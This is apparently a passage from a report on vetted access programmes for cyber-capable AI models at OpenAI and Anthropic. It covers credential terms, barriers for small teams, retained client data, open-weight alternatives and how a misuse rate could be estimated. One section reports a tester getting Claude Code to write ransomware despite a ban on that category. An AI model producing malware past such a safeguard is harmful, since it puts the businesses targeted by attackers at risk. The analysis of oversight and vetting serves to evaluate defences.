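Under OpenAI's August terms, member organisations may not share or sell their access, and they must report suspected misuse immediately. If somebody uses a member's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party suffers a loss, the member may have to cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on liability. This gives an established company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it won't deter a front company with no assets.

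#### Misuse by approved users

Helton's test shows why a provider has to monitor users after approving them. His approval didn't cover ransomware, but he got Claude Code to write some with Opus 4.7. He concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust" and that the ban on ransomware was closer to a suggestion than a security control.

This was one user's test in April, and both the tiers and the safeguards have changed since. Even so, it suggests that approval for one category of work could weaken the protection against another. Helton did not intend to use the ransomware, but a dishonest member could have made the same request.

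Neither company presents its checks as complete protection. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that OpenAI combines them with its other cyber safeguards.

### Objections to gated access

#### Small teams have a harder time getting in

Large companies already have the accreditations, legal departments and managed devices that the higher tiers require. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies as supporters of its programme, eight of which are banks or investment firms. An independent researcher who develops exploits for a living can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red as an individual, however good their record.

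The companies reply that access should grow with trust, and that they offer help to smaller teams. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits, and Anthropic announced $35 million for organisations that fix open-source software or improve how others fix it. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also invites maintainers and nonprofits to request subsidised access, but doesn't guarantee it.

Credits help people who can't afford the models, but they don't change who qualifies for the higher tiers. Under Anthropic's evidence rules, a researcher could get around this by registering a one-person firm and applying with a recent CVE credit in the firm's name. That is a fair test of skill, but it excludes newcomers who haven't yet found and reported a flaw. Maintainers who mainly need to find and fix flaws are better served, because they can apply for Defense Access.

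#### The provider decides what counts as legitimate research

Both companies reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion. If an individual fails OpenAI's verification, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue users and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

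Somebody has to decide whom to trust, and the provider has the usage records needed to do so. Anthropic relies partly on outside judgments, such as testing accreditations and CVE credits, so it doesn't define legitimate work alone. Keeping the checks secret makes it harder for a front company to prepare for them.

These are good reasons for the provider to make the initial decision, but not the final one. Neither company's help pages describe an independent appeal, and reapplying sends the case back to the organisation that rejected it. The US government's role in Specialized Access adds an outside view, but that role may worry foreign applicants, especially after the export controls of June 2026.

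#### Retained records may contain clients' secrets

A security assessment can list every unfixed flaw in a product. Cornelißen points out that members of Anthropic's programme must let the company retain and monitor such material, and advises teams to consult their data protection and security staff first. A thief who broke into the company's records could find instructions for attacking many businesses at once. A testing firm may also have promised its clients that no outsider would see the results.

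Anthropic's answer to the confidentiality problem is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-hosted storage mentioned earlier. Until it is generally available, a firm without an exemption has to get its clients' agreement or keep their most sensitive material out of Claude. Removing retention for everyone would solve the problem, but would leave the provider few ways to detect a dishonest member.

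#### Blocked defenders can use open-weight models

The developer who switched to GLM-5.3 after Claude stopped checking his project did not have to show a passport or accept monitoring. Cornelißen adds that, according to the FBI, attackers already prefer models without safeguards. If honest developers and attackers can both get the same help elsewhere, an application process mainly inconveniences the honest developers.

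This objection is strong for routine work such as finding simple flaws, but weaker for work that needs the most capable cyber models, which open-weight models still trail by several months. During that time, gated access lets defenders find and fix flaws before most attackers can find them. Slow reviews of access requests reduce this benefit because they leave defenders less time.

### What the companies don't publish

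Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the rate of misuse among verified users, how many applicants they reject, how often they withdraw access, or what share of flags a person reviews. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether verification makes misuse ten times rarer, as in the earlier threshold example, or has little effect.

Attackers could even be more common among verified users than among ordinary users, because looser safeguards attract them. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of whom are attackers, and the checks reject 90% of the attackers and 5% of the honest applicants. That leaves 10 attackers among 9,415 approved users, or about 1 in 940. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary users were an attacker, attackers would be about ten times as common in the verified group, even though the checks had worked well. These numbers are invented, and the real share could be lower because having to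 reveal their identity to the provider may stop many attackers from applying.

Reviewing a random sample of requests could set an upper limit on the misuse rate, but confirming a low rate takes a lot of work. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of finding no misuse in n requests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n. To support the earlier assumption that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 requests and find no harmful ones. They would also have to recognise every attack in the sample, which may not be possible from the text alone.

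The companies could publish simpler figures much sooner, starting with how many accounts they have closed and why. They could also pay testers to apply under false identities, as they already pay people to attack their classifiers. The share of fake applicants who were approved would directly measure how effective the vetting is, without exposing any customer's work.
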